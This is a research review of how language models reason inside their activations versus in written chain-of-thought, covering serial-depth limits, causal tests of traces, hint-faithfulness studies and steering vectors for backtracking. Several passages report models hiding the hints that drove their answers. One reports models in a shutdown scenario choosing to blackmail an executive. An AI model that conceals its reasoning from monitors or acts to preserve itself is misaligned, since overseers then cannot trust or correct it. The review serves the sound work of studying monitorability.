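A model can also prepare for text it will write several tokens later. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature led the model to write a different line, ending in "habit". Steering these features affected the final word only when applied at the line break, not at later tokens. The researchers found such features in about half the poems they examined.

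In *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.1*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) looked for planning in mathematics. They trained small models from scratch on computer-generated word problems that included quantities the question didn't require. The models' solutions usually used only the necessary quantities, which probes could already identify from activations just before the first step. When a model calculated something unnecessary, the probe had often marked it as necessary in advance, so the mistake seems to arise before the model starts writing. The result shows that next-token training can produce this kind of planning, but because these models were trained only on such problems, it doesn't show that commercial models plan the same way.

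Depth mattered more than size in these experiments. A narrow 16-layer model did better than a wide 4-layer model with more parameters.

### Why the number of layers sets a limit

A model's layers run once per token, in a fixed order. Suppose a model works out "Texas" at layer 40 but can look up a state's capital only at layer 30. It can't combine the two facts in that pass, even though it has both. Pan and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers copied an activation from a late layer back into an earlier one, and the model then correctly answered some two-step questions it had been getting wrong. A reader commenting on Anthropic's *tracing the thoughts of a large language model* drew a related conclusion, that a model must have a second copy of a skill in later layers if it needs the skill twice in one pass and the second use depends on the first.

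Some long calculations need only a few steps in sequence because much of the work can be done in parallel. Adding 1,000 numbers takes only ten rounds if the model adds them in pairs, then adds the resulting sums in pairs, and so on. For other problems, nobody knows how to do this because each step depends on the one before. Complexity theorists widely believe, but haven't proved, that some problems that can be solved reasonably fast step by step have no such parallel shortcut.

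Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) defined a measure of this, called opaque serial depth, in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. It is the length of the longest chain of simple operations a model can carry out between one readable point and the next, where written tokens count as readable. For Google's Gemma 3 models, they calculated an upper bound of 4,490 operations for the 1-billion-parameter model and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model. The larger model has 27 times as many parameters, but its upper bound is only 2.6 times as high.

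*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) counts operations slightly differently and gives an approximate formula for a standard model:

$\text{depth} \approx L\,(17 + \log_2 S + 4\log_2 d)$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ is the length of each activation and $S$ is the number of tokens in the text. Both logarithms are rounded up to whole numbers. For 60 layers, $d = 8{,}192$ and $S = 131{,}072$, the depth is $60 \times (17 + 17 + 52) = 5{,}160$. Doubling $d$ raises the depth only to 5,400, because a wider model mostly does more in parallel. Doubling the number of layers raises it to 10,320.

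A model can get around the limit by writing down intermediate results, which returns them to the first layer. A trace of 1,000 tokens therefore allows up to 5.16 million operations in sequence, but no more than 5,160 of them can run in a row without going through a token. This is why some safety researchers expect sufficiently long calculations to leave evidence in the text.

The formula gives an upper limit on what the architecture can compute. It doesn't show how many steps of recall or algebra a trained model can do within that limit, so researchers have to measure this directly.

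### How much can recent models do without writing?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tested models on questions that chain real facts together, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The models had to answer immediately. According to Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions right. GPT-4, from 2023, got 9.7% and 3.9%. Always guessing the most common answer would score under 5%. On four-step questions, every model was at or near chance.

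The Gemini figures may be somewhat too high. Greenblatt couldn't switch off that model's reasoning, so he started its answer for it and marked a response wrong if it came back with reasoning. But the service could occasionally have left reasoning out of the response, and this check would have missed it.

Much of the difficulty of multi-step questions lies in recalling each fact in time for the next step. Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 tables containing the answer to every step, so that it only had to look them up, and repeated the problem and the tables. It then got all the two-step and three-step questions right and more than 75% of the four-step ones. Failing at four steps without the tables therefore doesn't mean that the model has too few layers for four steps.

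On past AIME papers and similar tests, Opus 4.5 got 80% to 90% right without written reasoning and did no worse on hard problems than on easy ones, which strongly suggests memorisation. Greenblatt therefore assembled 907 mostly easy competition maths problems from less familiar sources. His *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025) reports that Opus 4.5 got 45% of these right when it answered immediately and 90.6% with up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning.

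Repeating the problem five times raised the score from 45% to 51%, and so did adding irrelevant text, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, before the answer. This filler is the same whatever the model has computed, so it can't return an intermediate result to the first layer as a written step does, but it gives the model more positions to work at in parallel. The gain was larger on pure arithmetic, where ten repeats raised Opus 4.5's score from about 46% to 60%. Greenblatt couldn't tell whether filler helps with anything else.

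Greenblatt also expressed the results as a time horizon, which is how long a person would need to solve problems that the model gets right half the time. *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (2025) puts this at 3.5 minutes for Opus 4.5 and finds that it has doubled about every nine months. The trend is rough because the human times are Opus 4.5's own estimates for a typical AIME qualifier. These tests are about a year old, and if the trend has continued, the newest models have a time horizon more than twice as long.

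### Reasoning in activations instead of text

Developers can also raise the limit by changing the architecture. A latent chain-of-thought model feeds activations back to its first layer instead of written tokens, so its opaque depth is the depth of one pass multiplied by the number of latent steps. A looped model runs the same layers several times per token. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* raises the possibility that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is two or three times as deep as its predecessors. Astra's written reasoning is much harder to monitor than theirs, but the cause is unclear. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said Astra's depth is less than twice that of GPT-4.

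Extra depth is only useful if training leads the model to use it. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, tested this on a three-layer model using CODI, a method that trains one model in two modes. In one mode, the model writes out its steps before answering, and in the other it produces a fixed number of vectors instead (six in the main experiments). Training pushes the activations just before the answer to match between the two modes.

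The task was to start with a number, then repeatedly multiply by the next input, add 1 and keep the remainder after dividing by 50. Inputs of 7, 4 and 3 give $7 \times 4 + 1 = 29$, then $29 \times 3 + 1 = 88$, which leaves 38. On such two-step problems, Liang and Pan used the logit lens and found the intermediate value (here 29) at all six latent positions. They then changed the second input and patched in activations from the run with the original input. Patching at the marker just before the latent vectors restored every answer. Patching at the first vector restored about 80%, at the second about 70% and at the later ones none, so the computation that affected the answer happened early. The last input took a separate, direct route to the answer.

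With three steps, the model still formed each intermediate value. With four or more, usually only the last one or two were detectable. The arithmetic makes this shortcut possible because some inputs erase information about earlier steps. Multiplying by 10, for example, leaves only five possible remainders after division by 50, so most of that information is lost. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 share a factor with 50 and erase at least some of the information, so the answer often depends mainly on the last few inputs.

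When Liang and Pan divided by 41 instead, the shortcut stopped working. Because 41 is prime, no multiplication merges different values, so every input still affects the answer. Accuracy fell sharply, and on long problems they could no longer find even the last intermediate value with the logit lens. In a separate test with 31 steps and a divisor of 50, they varied the number of latent vectors from 1 to 20, but adding more didn't reliably make the model work through more of the steps.

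## Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

The claim that a model's written reasoning led to its answer is separate from the claim that the reasoning describes how the model got there. Suppose a prompt contains a tip that the answer is B, and the model writes a page of biology that arrives at B without mentioning the tip. The page may well have caused the final "B", but it leaves out the main reason for it, which is the tip. Models also sometimes write out a correct check that has no effect on their answer.

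To test the first claim, researchers change the text, or the activations that go with it, and see whether the answer changes. To test the second, they need to know something about why the model gave its answer, so they usually introduce a reason themselves.

### With and without a trace

The simplest test is to stop the model from writing out its reasoning. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, did this to DeepSeek-R1 and three small models distilled from it by starting each trace with a statement that the thinking was finished. On MATH-500, having a trace improved accuracy by about 10% for the distilled models and about 5% for R1. The benefit of written reasoning is probably larger, because the models were still prompted to reason step by step and could do some of that in the answer.

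In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) told two ordinary chat models to give only a final answer. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 84.6% to 8.7%, and Qwen 2.5 7B's fell from 89.2% to 19.8%.

Writing out the reasoning helps, but its content may not be the reason, since more text also means more computation. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers at New York University found in 2024 that strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought. A year later, Subbarao Kambhampati's lab at Arizona State University replaced correct traces with wrong or irrelevant ones without hurting performance on a formal reasoning task. Researchers have to intervene on individual steps to find out what the content contributes on ordinary problems.

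### Which sentences change the answer

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured how much each sentence in a trace matters. They cut the trace just before the sentence and let the model continue 100 times, then did the same with the sentence left in. From the first set they kept only continuations that began with a sentence of different meaning. The sentence's importance is the difference between the two sets of final answers:

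$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \ln \dfrac{p(a)}{q(a)}$

Here $p(a)$ is the share of runs that end in answer $a$ when the sentence is replaced, and $q(a)$ is the share when it stays. The importance is zero if these shares are the same for every answer. If a problem has two candidate answers, and keeping the sentence changes the split from 50–50 to 80–20, the importance is $0.5 \ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 \ln(0.5/0.2) \approx 0.22$.

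The most important sentences, which Bogdan and colleagues call thought anchors, tended to set a plan or express doubt about earlier work. Calculations and recalled facts mattered less. But calculations matter most under an older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately. The methods disagree because a plan helps only after the model has carried it out, and the plan often already determines the calculations that follow.

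In one of their problems, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first counts four binary digits for each of the five digits and gets 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. In sentence 13, the model proposes converting the number to decimal instead. It gets 419,430, calculates that this takes 19 binary digits, and eventually explains the conflict with 20. Under resampling, the chance of a correct answer falls from sentence 6 to sentence 12 and jumps at sentence 13. Forcing an immediate answer doesn't reveal the jump, because at that point the model has only stated its plan and hasn't done the conversion.

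Bogdan and colleagues also found attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, often ones that lay out a plan or express doubt. Removing these heads hurt accuracy more than removing random heads. But the attention a sentence received from them was only weakly correlated (about 0.22) with its effect on later sentences.

This is good evidence that some sentences have a large causal effect, but it is harder to judge how common they are. The study used 20 traces from one 14-billion-parameter model, on problems it solved 25% to 75% of the time, where a single sentence can easily change the result. The analysis also excluded the rest of a trace once more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer.

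### Steps that seem to do nothing

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, came to a less flattering conclusion about the typical step. They slightly altered the numbers in a step, forced an immediate answer, and measured the change in the model's confidence in the answer it had originally given. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The score is the average size of the two effects:

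$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}| + |\Delta_{\text{altered}}|\right)$

The second test checks for redundancy. If a trace contains the same result twice, altering one copy doesn't change the answer while the other is intact. But the intact copy may be enough to preserve the answer even when everything before it is wrong.

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is at most 0.005, meaning an average change in confidence of half a percentage point or less. On MATH problems, nearly 60% of steps were decorative for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Many of the decorative steps were calculations, and some were checks. In some cases, the model wrote a correct check after an altered step but still gave the wrong answer.

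They also deleted steps outright. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy on MATH when they removed the lowest-scoring half of each trace, but lost accuracy quickly when they removed the highest-scoring steps. Training a smaller Nemotron model on 300 shortened traces cut its average output on MATH from 732 tokens to 488, with accuracy unchanged at 88%. (The paper describes this as a 66% reduction, but 66% is roughly what remained.)

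The method doesn't show that a third or more of the text contributes nothing to the answer, because it relies on forced answers, which Bogdan and colleagues found to miss the value of plans. Forced answers can also undervalue early calculations. If a problem takes ten steps in sequence, a model forced to answer after step two has almost no chance of giving the right number, whether or not step two is correct. Step two therefore scores close to zero even if the model could never reach step ten without it. This may partly explain why later steps scored higher on average.

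Deleting half the steps has a similar weakness. The shortened trace still contains results that the model obtained with the help of the deleted steps, so the test doesn't show that the model could have reached those results without them. The training result is stronger evidence of waste because that model had to produce the shorter traces itself, though they were only a third shorter.

Zhao and colleagues also found some evidence inside the model that it uses some steps and ignores others. They made a steering vector from the difference between activations at high-scoring and low-scoring steps, then tested it on cases in which a distilled 7-billion-parameter model had ignored an altered step and answered correctly. Adding the vector at that step made the answer wrong in 55% of these cases, compared with 4% for a random vector. The choice of vector mattered less when they steered a model to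 ignore a harmful step. On AIME problems, steering with their vector corrected up to 91% of a Nemotron model's answers, but a random vector corrected 77%.

### When researchers damage the reasoning

A false step in the written reasoning usually doesn't lead to a false answer, although it should if the text matters. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted traces from nine open models at five points and inserted text such as a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, random characters or a paragraph of Wikipedia. The model then continued eight times, and it counted as recovered if at least five of the answers were right. Recovery was nearly perfect in most cases. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps, with some of their own reasoning between each.

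The continuations show how the models recover. After a passage about slavery and the American Civil War, one model wrote that its problem was about a two-digit number and went back to it. Expressions of doubt normally made up about 15% of sentences, but they became more frequent right after an insertion and returned to normal within about five sentences. Recovery also took extra text. The Wikipedia paragraph lengthened most models' traces by more than 50%, and the smallest model's by 665%. These models repaired the damage in writing, which suggests that the writing has some use.

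Accuracy fell most consistently when another model reworded the trace without changing its meaning. After the rewording, the models expressed doubt about half as often as normal, and the rate did not recover. For four of the five models, rewording only the first tenth of the trace made the whole trace about 60% shorter. The style of the text therefore affects what a model does next, even when the content is the same.

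Other results from this study do suggest that the existing text has little effect on whether a model recovers. When the weakest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, continued damaged traces from the much stronger QwQ-32B, it recovered on 67.1% of problems, barely more than the 65.3% it recovered on when the damaged traces were its own. QwQ-32B recovered on 97.1% of the weak model's traces. But von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model could already solve, so a model that ignored the damaged trace and started again would usually have succeeded.

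*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) gives two more reasons why edits can understate the effect of text. The first is that models often ignore or quickly overwrite sentences they would not have written themselves. The researchers tested this with a scenario in which an AI assistant, about to be shut down, can blackmail the executive responsible. Inserting handwritten sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concerns hardly changed how often models chose blackmail. When the researchers instead resampled until the model produced a sentence with the same meaning, the effects were much larger, and some sentences eliminated blackmail.

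The second reason is that deleted ideas reappear later in the trace. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until an idea was absent from the rest of the trace. With a single deletion, all types of sentence in the blackmail traces seemed about equally important. Once the ideas were fully removed, plans had the largest effect. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them made almost no difference, though a reader of those traces could easily have concluded that the motive was a wish to survive. These results come from decisions where several outcomes are plausible, and editing a mathematical proof may have different effects.

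### Moving activations between runs

Activation patching can show whether the answer depends on the activations at the trace's tokens. Zhang and colleagues used pairs of simple questions, such as whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides and the same question about a hexagon, and copied activations from one question's trace into the other's. Patching the token that differed between the two traces' conclusions moved the model up to about halfway towards the other answer. Patching this token shifted the answer in the early and middle layers, but the effect faded in the later layers, where patching the answer's own tokens began to matter. This suggests that attention heads in the middle layers copy information from the trace to the answer.

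The experiment shows that the model's final answer causally depends on the conclusion of its trace. The patched token was in the trace's closing phrase, which already stated the answer, so the experiment does not show how the model reached that conclusion.

Mehrafarin and colleagues patched activations in the other direction, from a run with written reasoning into one told to answer directly. They copied the activation at one token and one layer of the reasoning run into the last position of the direct prompt, then let the model continue. At least one such patch led to the right answer for 99.5% of GSM8K problems in Llama and 99.7% in Qwen, including nearly all the problems that the original trace got wrong. They interpret this as evidence that activations can contain what is needed to solve a problem even when the text fails.

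The word "can" is important because the researchers made many attempts on each problem. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and they patched every other one, so a trace of 150 tokens allows about 2,400 patches. Most individual patches failed, but the share of problems with at least one success rises with the number of tries, as it does with pass@k. When the researchers replaced the successful activations with random vectors of the same size, 20.7% of the patches still worked.

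Many of these patches probably triggered step-by-step writing rather than supplying a finished solution. In Llama, patches worked 62.5% of the time when the model went on to write out full reasoning, but only 10.8% of the time when it gave just an answer. The activations that worked best came from the first quarter of the trace, before most of the calculation had taken place. When the model had enough room to write, patching a single early location recovered up to 80% of problems, close to the 84.6% that Llama solves when asked to reason step by step.

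### Do models mention a planted hint?

Researchers test whether reasoning traces are truthful by asking a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint that favours one answer. The hint might be a professor's opinion or an answer left in the file's metadata. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint almost certainly influenced it, and a truthful trace should mention the hint.

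*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in tests published in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young repeated the test on 12 open models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged hints designed to test their consistency 35.5% of the time, and hints that appealed to a user's or expert's opinion 53.9% of the time.

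The figures also depend on whether one checks the trace or the answer, and on what counts as acknowledgement. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) covers 10,506 cases where a model followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, the trace contained words related to the hint that the answer shown to the user left out. Only 11.8% had no such words in either place. This is a weaker test than the one behind the 39.7% figure, though the result looks much better, because a trace can mention the professor's opinion and appear to set it aside, and the model can still give the answer the professor favoured.

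Training gives little reason to expect more faithful reasoning, because RLVR rewards correct answers. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts reinforcement learning encourages truthful traces. According to the summary of the 2025 tests in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), this kind of training made models disclose hints more often at first, but the improvement soon levelled off.

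Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving something out is different from misdescribing it. A trace compresses a large computation into a few paragraphs, so it has to omit most of the details. In some of the models they tested, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test were faithful according to other measures. Allowing more computation raised the share of traces that mentioned the hint, to as much as 90% in some settings. They argue that a missing hint doesn't prove a trace is untruthful, but they don't claim that all traces are truthful.

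Some omissions matter more than others, though, to a reader relying on the trace. If a hint changed the model's answer to B, the reader needs to know about the hint to understand why the model chose B. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that people should not treat a trace as an explanation without separate evidence that it is faithful, but they still consider traces useful for communication and monitoring.

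### Text that carries a hint without mentioning it

A trace that omits a hint could be a justification for an answer the model has already chosen, or it could be real reasoning that the hint has biased. To test this, Macar and colleagues took 40 questions on which a professor's supposed opinion made a distilled 14-billion-parameter model more likely to give a particular wrong answer. For each question, they picked a trace that reached this answer without mentioning the professor. They then gave the model the same question without the hint, along with the first few sentences of that trace, and had it continue from there 100 times.

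The more of the trace they included, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, even though the hint was gone. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The word "wait" was also 30% less common in traces written with a hint. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning, in which the hint affects which facts the model brings up and whether it rechecks them. The text here helps cause the answer but omits part of the reason for it, so the two questions at the start of this section have different answers.

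They found something similar when Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job applicants whose CVs differed only in the name. Its reasoning traces almost never mentioned ethnicity or gender. Across eight CVs, though, differences in the kinds of sentences in the traces accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap in decisions between Black women and white men. This estimate comes from a regression and was statistically significant for five of the eight CVs, so it is weaker evidence than the experiment with hints. If the estimate is right, each sentence calling a candidate overqualified might look reasonable, and the bias would show only in how often such sentences appear for each group.

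### Is the reasoning mainly latent?

In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026), Wenshuo Wang compares three explanations for why reasoning models do well. The reasoning might happen mainly in the sequence of activations, with the text reflecting only part of it; it might happen mainly in the text; or the extra computation might help regardless of its form. Wang argues that the first should be the default assumption, because traces are often unfaithful, probes can detect whether an answer will be correct before the text shows it, and changing activations can improve reasoning without any written steps.

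Wang also compared the three directly, giving methods based on each about the same amount of computation. The winner depended on the task:

| Task | Best method | Lead over the next best (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school word problems (GSM8K-Platinum) | Changing activations | 1.9 |
| Questions that require a written search plan (HotpotQA) | Written reasoning | 2.3 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | More sampling or search | 3.4 |
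| Programming (HumanEval+) | No clear winner | 0.6 |

On the word problems, damaging the text while preserving the key activations did less harm than the reverse. But the margins were small, and the activations mattered more than the text only on the easiest mathematics. Written reasoning did well on HotpotQA partly because the set-up made the answer depend on the written plan. Wang accepts that the latent view is a working assumption with exceptions.

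The text and the activations are also hard to separate as causes of the answer, because each affects the other. Preserving the activations at the end of a trace may also preserve information the model has already taken from the text.

The main objection to the latent view is that it fits easy problems best. When a problem needs more sequential steps than fit in one forward pass, the model has to store intermediate results in the text. GSM8K and much of MATH no longer require this of strong models, and these are the tests on which researchers have found so many apparently useless steps.

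The evidence on difficulty supports this reply. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into traces and finds that how much the text constrains the answer depends on the task's difficulty. Research described in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* found that answers depend more on the trace when problems need more computation and when the model has had reasoning training. Larger models without that training tend to answer without relying on what they have written.

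The most recent hint experiments support the same conclusion. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) repeats, on eleven models, a 2025 test by Emmons and colleagues. Some hints give the answer directly, while others require a calculation. In an invented example, the model must find the remainder when $7 \times 3 + 2$ is divided by 4, which is 3, and convert it to a letter, counting A as 0, to get D. A model can follow the first kind of hint without writing anything about it, but to use the second kind it generally has to do the calculation. The 2025 test found that this calculation shows up in the trace, and the finding held across the eleven models.

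This reply applies only to the intermediate results that a model can't do without, and a trace can contain all of those while leaving out why the model chose one approach over another. Those results also don't have to be in plain words. Kambhampati compares traces to someone mumbling to jog their memory, where the words help without describing what is going on. Recent models can also solve many of the easier competition problems without writing any steps, so the strongest models may now write traces they don't need for problems that once required them.

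## Which internal features drive checking, backtracking and planning?

Researchers trying to connect a model's reasoning text to its activations often start with checking and backtracking, because phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" make these behaviours easy to find. They label sentences by what they do, look for a direction or feature that goes with one label, then strengthen or weaken it and see whether the behaviour becomes more or less common. Fewer studies run the harder test of whether this makes the answers better or worse.

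### Steering one behaviour at a time

In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to label the sentences in traces from models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. These models wrote about twice as much as comparable models without reasoning training (27.6 sentences versus 14.4). They also devoted a larger share of their text to expressing uncertainty, testing examples and backtracking (abandoning one approach for another).

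To build steering vectors, the researchers generated traces for 500 tasks in ten categories, from mathematical logic to lateral thinking. For each behaviour, they took the difference of means between sentences with that label and the traces as a whole. They included the token just before each sentence, where the model may be deciding what to do next. This gave a candidate vector $u$ at every layer. To choose a layer, they used attribution patching, a cheap approximation to activation patching:

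$\Delta L \approx u \cdot \dfrac{\partial L}{\partial a}$

Here $a$ is the activation and $L$ is a measure of the model's output. The gradient estimates the effect of adding $u$ without a separate run for each layer. The best layers were in the middle of the network, such as layer 12 of 32 in the Llama model.

On 50 new tasks, adding a vector generally made its behaviour more common, and subtracting it made the behaviour less common. The test measured how much of the text showed each behaviour, on traces of at most 1,000 tokens, so it can't show whether more backtracking leads to better answers.

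### A backtracking direction from the base model

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied what happens before a model backtracks, using 300 prompts and one distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They computed a vector by averaging activations at positions before the backtracking sentence, rather than at the sentence itself. The vector worked best when it came from about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking, usually around the start of the previous sentence.

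They then ran the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the same traces and computed a vector from its activations at layer 10. Adding this vector to the reasoning model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, about as often as adding a vector from the reasoning model's own activations did. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would usually have a similarity within 0.03 of zero. But neither vector made the base model backtrack. The base model apparently represents something that only the reasoning model uses to trigger backtracking.

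The researchers also ruled out some simpler explanations. The base model's vector doesn't directly raise the score of "wait" or "but" as the next token. Amplifying the existing activations had much less effect, as did vectors for deduction and for restating the problem. Random noise made the model write "wait" somewhat more often, but the backtracking vector had a far larger effect.

Counting words is an imperfect way to measure backtracking. Without steering, GPT-4o classified 63% of the sentences flagged by the word count as backtracking, but only 48% at the highest steering strength checked. Some of the increase under steering may therefore be extra "waits" with no change of approach. When the researchers read flagged sentences themselves, they judged about 83% to be backtracking.

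The direction also predicts backtracking poorly. It is present in activations across most of the trace, and the model sometimes backtracks without it. Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking. Probes built to predict backtracking do better, according to *Characterizing Backtracking in CoT through Internal Probes and Surface-Level Features*, which found that they beat predictions from the text alone. But at a threshold with 5% false alarms, they caught at most 47% of cases.

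It is still unclear what the direction represents. Ward and colleagues tested whether it stands for uncertainty, but say in a summary of the work that the results were inconclusive. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) started with confidence instead. They had three 32-billion-parameter models rate their confidence from 0 to 9 each time they proposed an answer. The difference between the mean activations for high and low ratings gave them a direction for confidence.

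Adding this direction made the model less likely to backtrack at its next word, and subtracting it made backtracking more likely. In Olmo 3 32B, adding it lowered the probability of a word such as "wait" by 22 percentage points, and subtracting it raised that probability by 36. A second direction, built from the difference between final and earlier answer proposals, was about as effective at changing backtracking but hardly changed the model's stated confidence. The two directions were almost perpendicular, so there is more than one way to make a model backtrack, and one of them seems to involve something like confidence.

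Cheng and colleagues also checked whether the models behave this way without steering. In Olmo and Qwen, activations further along the confidence direction correlated with committing to an answer (0.49 and 0.64), but in a distilled DeepSeek model the correlation was zero. Ward and colleagues also studied a distilled DeepSeek model, so confidence may not be the concept they were looking for.

*Backtracking is Decorative* describes the backtracking mechanism more fully, in one model trained with reinforcement learning. The mechanism has four parts, which are a sensor, an evaluator that tracks whether the current line of reasoning is correct, a gate that combines the two, and a component that writes the interrupting word. The base model already has every part except the gate. Steering along a few directions was not enough to reproduce the gate, which is consistent with the suspicion that a single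 backtracking vector captures only part of the mechanism.

### Forty-six reasoning features

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, used a sparse autoencoder instead of labelled sentences. They picked ten words, such as "maybe" and "wait", that DeepSeek-R1 writes much more often than people do in worked solutions. They scored all 65,536 features of an autoencoder for a distilled Llama model by how strongly each activated around those words. They inspected the top 200 by hand and kept 46 that seemed to track uncertainty, exploration or reflection. None of the 46 had a close match in the base model, though their matching method can miss a feature whose direction has shifted.

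In the headline result, amplifying such features raised the model's score by 13.4 points on AIME 2024, 2.2 on MATH-500 and 4 on GPQA Diamond, with traces 14% to 21% longer. The detailed results don't support the conclusion that the features improved scores by making the model think for longer. Each score below is for the most common answer in four attempts.

| Feature amplified | AIME 2024 (of 30) | AIME trace (thousand tokens) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
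|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 12.4 | 93.2 | 50.0 |
| 61104 | 20 | 12.0 | 95.0 | 53.0 |
| 16441 | 18 | 14.0 | 95.0 | 54.0 |
| 4395 | 17 | 14.7 | 95.4 | 52.0 |
| 16778 | 17 | 14.1 | 94.0 | 51.0 |
| 3942 | 17 | 11.1 | 93.0 | 46.5 |

Longer traces don't explain the largest gain. Feature 61104, which produced that 13.4-point gain, made traces slightly shorter on all three tests. Feature 16778 produced the longest traces on average but raised the AIME score by only one problem.

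Chance might explain the gain on AIME, which is four problems. Even if the steered model gained four problems and lost none, all four differences would favor it by chance one time in sixteen, and this was the best of ten features tested. Steering with any feature in the table gave a higher AIME score than no steering, even with feature 3942, which gave lower scores on the other two tests. The unsteered model's AIME score may therefore have been low by chance.

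The MATH-500 gain is probably overstated, because Galichin and colleagues chose nine of the ten features for their good results on MATH-500 in an earlier round. In that round, only 9 of the 46 features improved accuracy by half a point or more, and 8 lowered it by 2 to 4 points. The GPQA gain is about eight questions out of 198, again for the best features of the ten.

Choosing features by the words around them is also risky. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, took candidate reasoning features from several model families and inserted a few words associated with each feature into non-reasoning text. Across 22 settings, this activated between 45% and 90% of the candidates. Many such features may therefore be detecting the vocabulary of reasoning. Steering with them can still change what a model writes, but calling them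 "reasoning features" probably overstates what they detect.

### Can activations show that an answer is right?

Checking helps only if something in the model distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) cut traces into pieces that each ended in an intermediate answer, then trained small probes to predict from the activation at the end of each piece whether its answer was correct. They measured the probes by ROC-AUC, the chance that a random correct answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. Most probes reached an ROC-AUC above 0.7, and the one for a distilled 32-billion-parameter model reached over 0.9 on AIME.

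The signal is present before the model reaches an answer. On MATH problems, a probe on an 8-billion-parameter model was about 65% accurate when the model was a tenth of the way to its next intermediate answer, and 79% accurate at its best. A probe on a version of Llama without reasoning training was much less accurate.

As with other probes for errors, part of the signal may reflect the difficulty of the problem. The probes also transferred unevenly. One trained on GSM8K scored 0.80 on MATH, close to the 0.84 of a probe trained on MATH, but only 0.56 on logic puzzles.

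Zhang and colleagues used a probe to stop the model once an answer looked good enough, which cut token use by 24% without reducing accuracy. They conclude that models encode information about correctness but don't use it efficiently. *The Termination Circuit: How Reasoning Models Stop Thinking* traces the decision to stop in a small Qwen model to a few feed-forward blocks near the end of the network. The model had typically settled on its answer about halfway through its reasoning.

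### Kinds of reasoning step, including planning

Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (September 2026) examined more ordinary steps in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*. They divided traces into eight kinds of operation, including recalling a formula, deduction, arithmetic, and decomposition (splitting a problem into smaller ones). Probes could tell the eight apart in all three of the study's main models, and did so best in the middle layers. For Qwen3-8B, the probes' average score was 0.94 on the same scale as above, compared with 0.85 for a classifier given only the words and 0.72 for one given only the position in the trace.

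The same token also had different activations depending on the operation around it. When the researchers stopped the first token of a new step from attending to the 30 tokens before it, the signal for that kind of step weakened. The model therefore builds this signal partly from what it has just written.

The probes worked almost as well on steps with factual errors (0.955) as on comparable steps without them (0.971). They still identify arithmetic when the model does it badly, so knowing the kind of step is little help in judging whether it is correct. GPT-5 labeled the steps and matched the human majority on 76% of a small sample, so the categories are approximate.

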